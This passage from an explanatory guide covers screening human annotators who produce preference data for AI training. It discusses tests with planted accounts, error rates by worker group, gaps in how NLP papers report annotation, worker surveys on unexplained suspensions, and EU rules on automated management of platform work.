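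Planting 30 accounts of each of the four types, with 40 comparisons per account at five minutes per comparison, takes 400 hours. At $15 an hour, that costs $6,000, or about 1% of a $500,000 contract for preference data. If the collector changes its thresholds after seeing the results, it needs to test them on newly planted accounts, because it chose the new thresholds to catch the old accounts.

These limits apply only to attackers who behave like the planted ones. To find out what a cleverer attacker could do, the collector can tell a few testers how the checks work and pay them a bonus for every false label that gets through.

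### What to record

The collector should record at least four results. The table gives them for the earlier rule, which removed anyone who matched the consensus on fewer than 28 of 40 comparisons. It assumes that the majority annotators choose the polite boiler email 73% of the time, the minority 27% and the random clickers 50%, and that each label costs $1.25.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Catch rate by type of bad annotator | 99% of random clickers, 42% of spammers who choose the longer response and match the consensus 70% of the time |
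| False rejection rate by group | 0.4% of the majority, 69% of the minority |
| Change in the labels | Share choosing the polite email rises from 67% to 71% |
| Cost per accepted label | Rises from $1.25 to $1.42 |

The true share of all honest annotators who choose the polite email is 68%, so the rule made the result less accurate. But a collector that recorded only the catch rate for random clickers would think the rule had worked very well.

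Publishing these results would let other people judge the data, but researchers often leave out even basic details. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported how researchers recruited annotators for 90% of the tasks, but described the annotators' training for only 19% and included the instructions for 34%. They gave less detail about annotation used to evaluate models than about annotation used to build datasets.

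Without knowing how researchers trained and removed annotators, a reader can't tell whether high agreement means that the task was clear or that the annotators who disagreed were gone. These omissions don't show that the work was careless.

### Reasons and appeals

Workers often don't know what the checks require. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 36% called them very unclear. Some 31% had been suspended, and 88% of them were not paid during the suspension. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so these percentages may not hold for data workers in general. They also don't show how many of the suspensions were mistakes.

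Outlier probably suspended at least one worker by mistake. The former worker received a notice in February about breaking community guidelines, emailed support, and got what looked like an automated reply. The worker went three months without work before a manager they happened to know had the suspension lifted. Someone without such a contact might never have regained access.

Some flags may also be the collector's fault. Most of the workers surveyed had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those workers said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay. Someone who skims to meet a target will look like a spammer, so a reviewer should check how much time the annotator had.

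Platforms hold back their reasons partly to avoid helping cheats. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told the interviewers that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". A collector can usually give a useful reason without revealing the whole system. It could show the annotator three gold questions they missed and stop using them. Checking three replacements would cost about $38 if ten people spent five minutes each on every question at $15 an hour.

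The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) makes some of this a legal duty for platforms that use automated systems to manage paid work. It covers work done in the EU wherever the platform is based, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

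The directive also affects several of the checks. Platforms have to tell workers which main factors their automated decisions use and how much each counts, so they can't keep a reputation score entirely secret. They may not use automated systems to identify a worker by comparing the worker's biometric data with a database of other people's, which seems to rule out the strongest test for duplicate accounts. Matching a selfie to the worker's own passport is presumably still allowed. Platforms also may not process personal data to infer workers' political opinions or ethnic origin, so a collector that wants to measure false rejection rates for such groups would probably have to ask people directly. Workers can take their ratings to another platform, which should help good annotators who would otherwise have to start again. Unpaid voters on a leaderboard get none of these rights from the directive.

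Successful appeals reveal some false rejections, but a small number of appeals doesn't show that a check is fair. People may not know that they can appeal, or may have found other work. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, reports that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop data workers in Asia and Africa from seeking redress. A collector should therefore also review a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed. The reviewer should know the subject and should not see the score that led to the removal.
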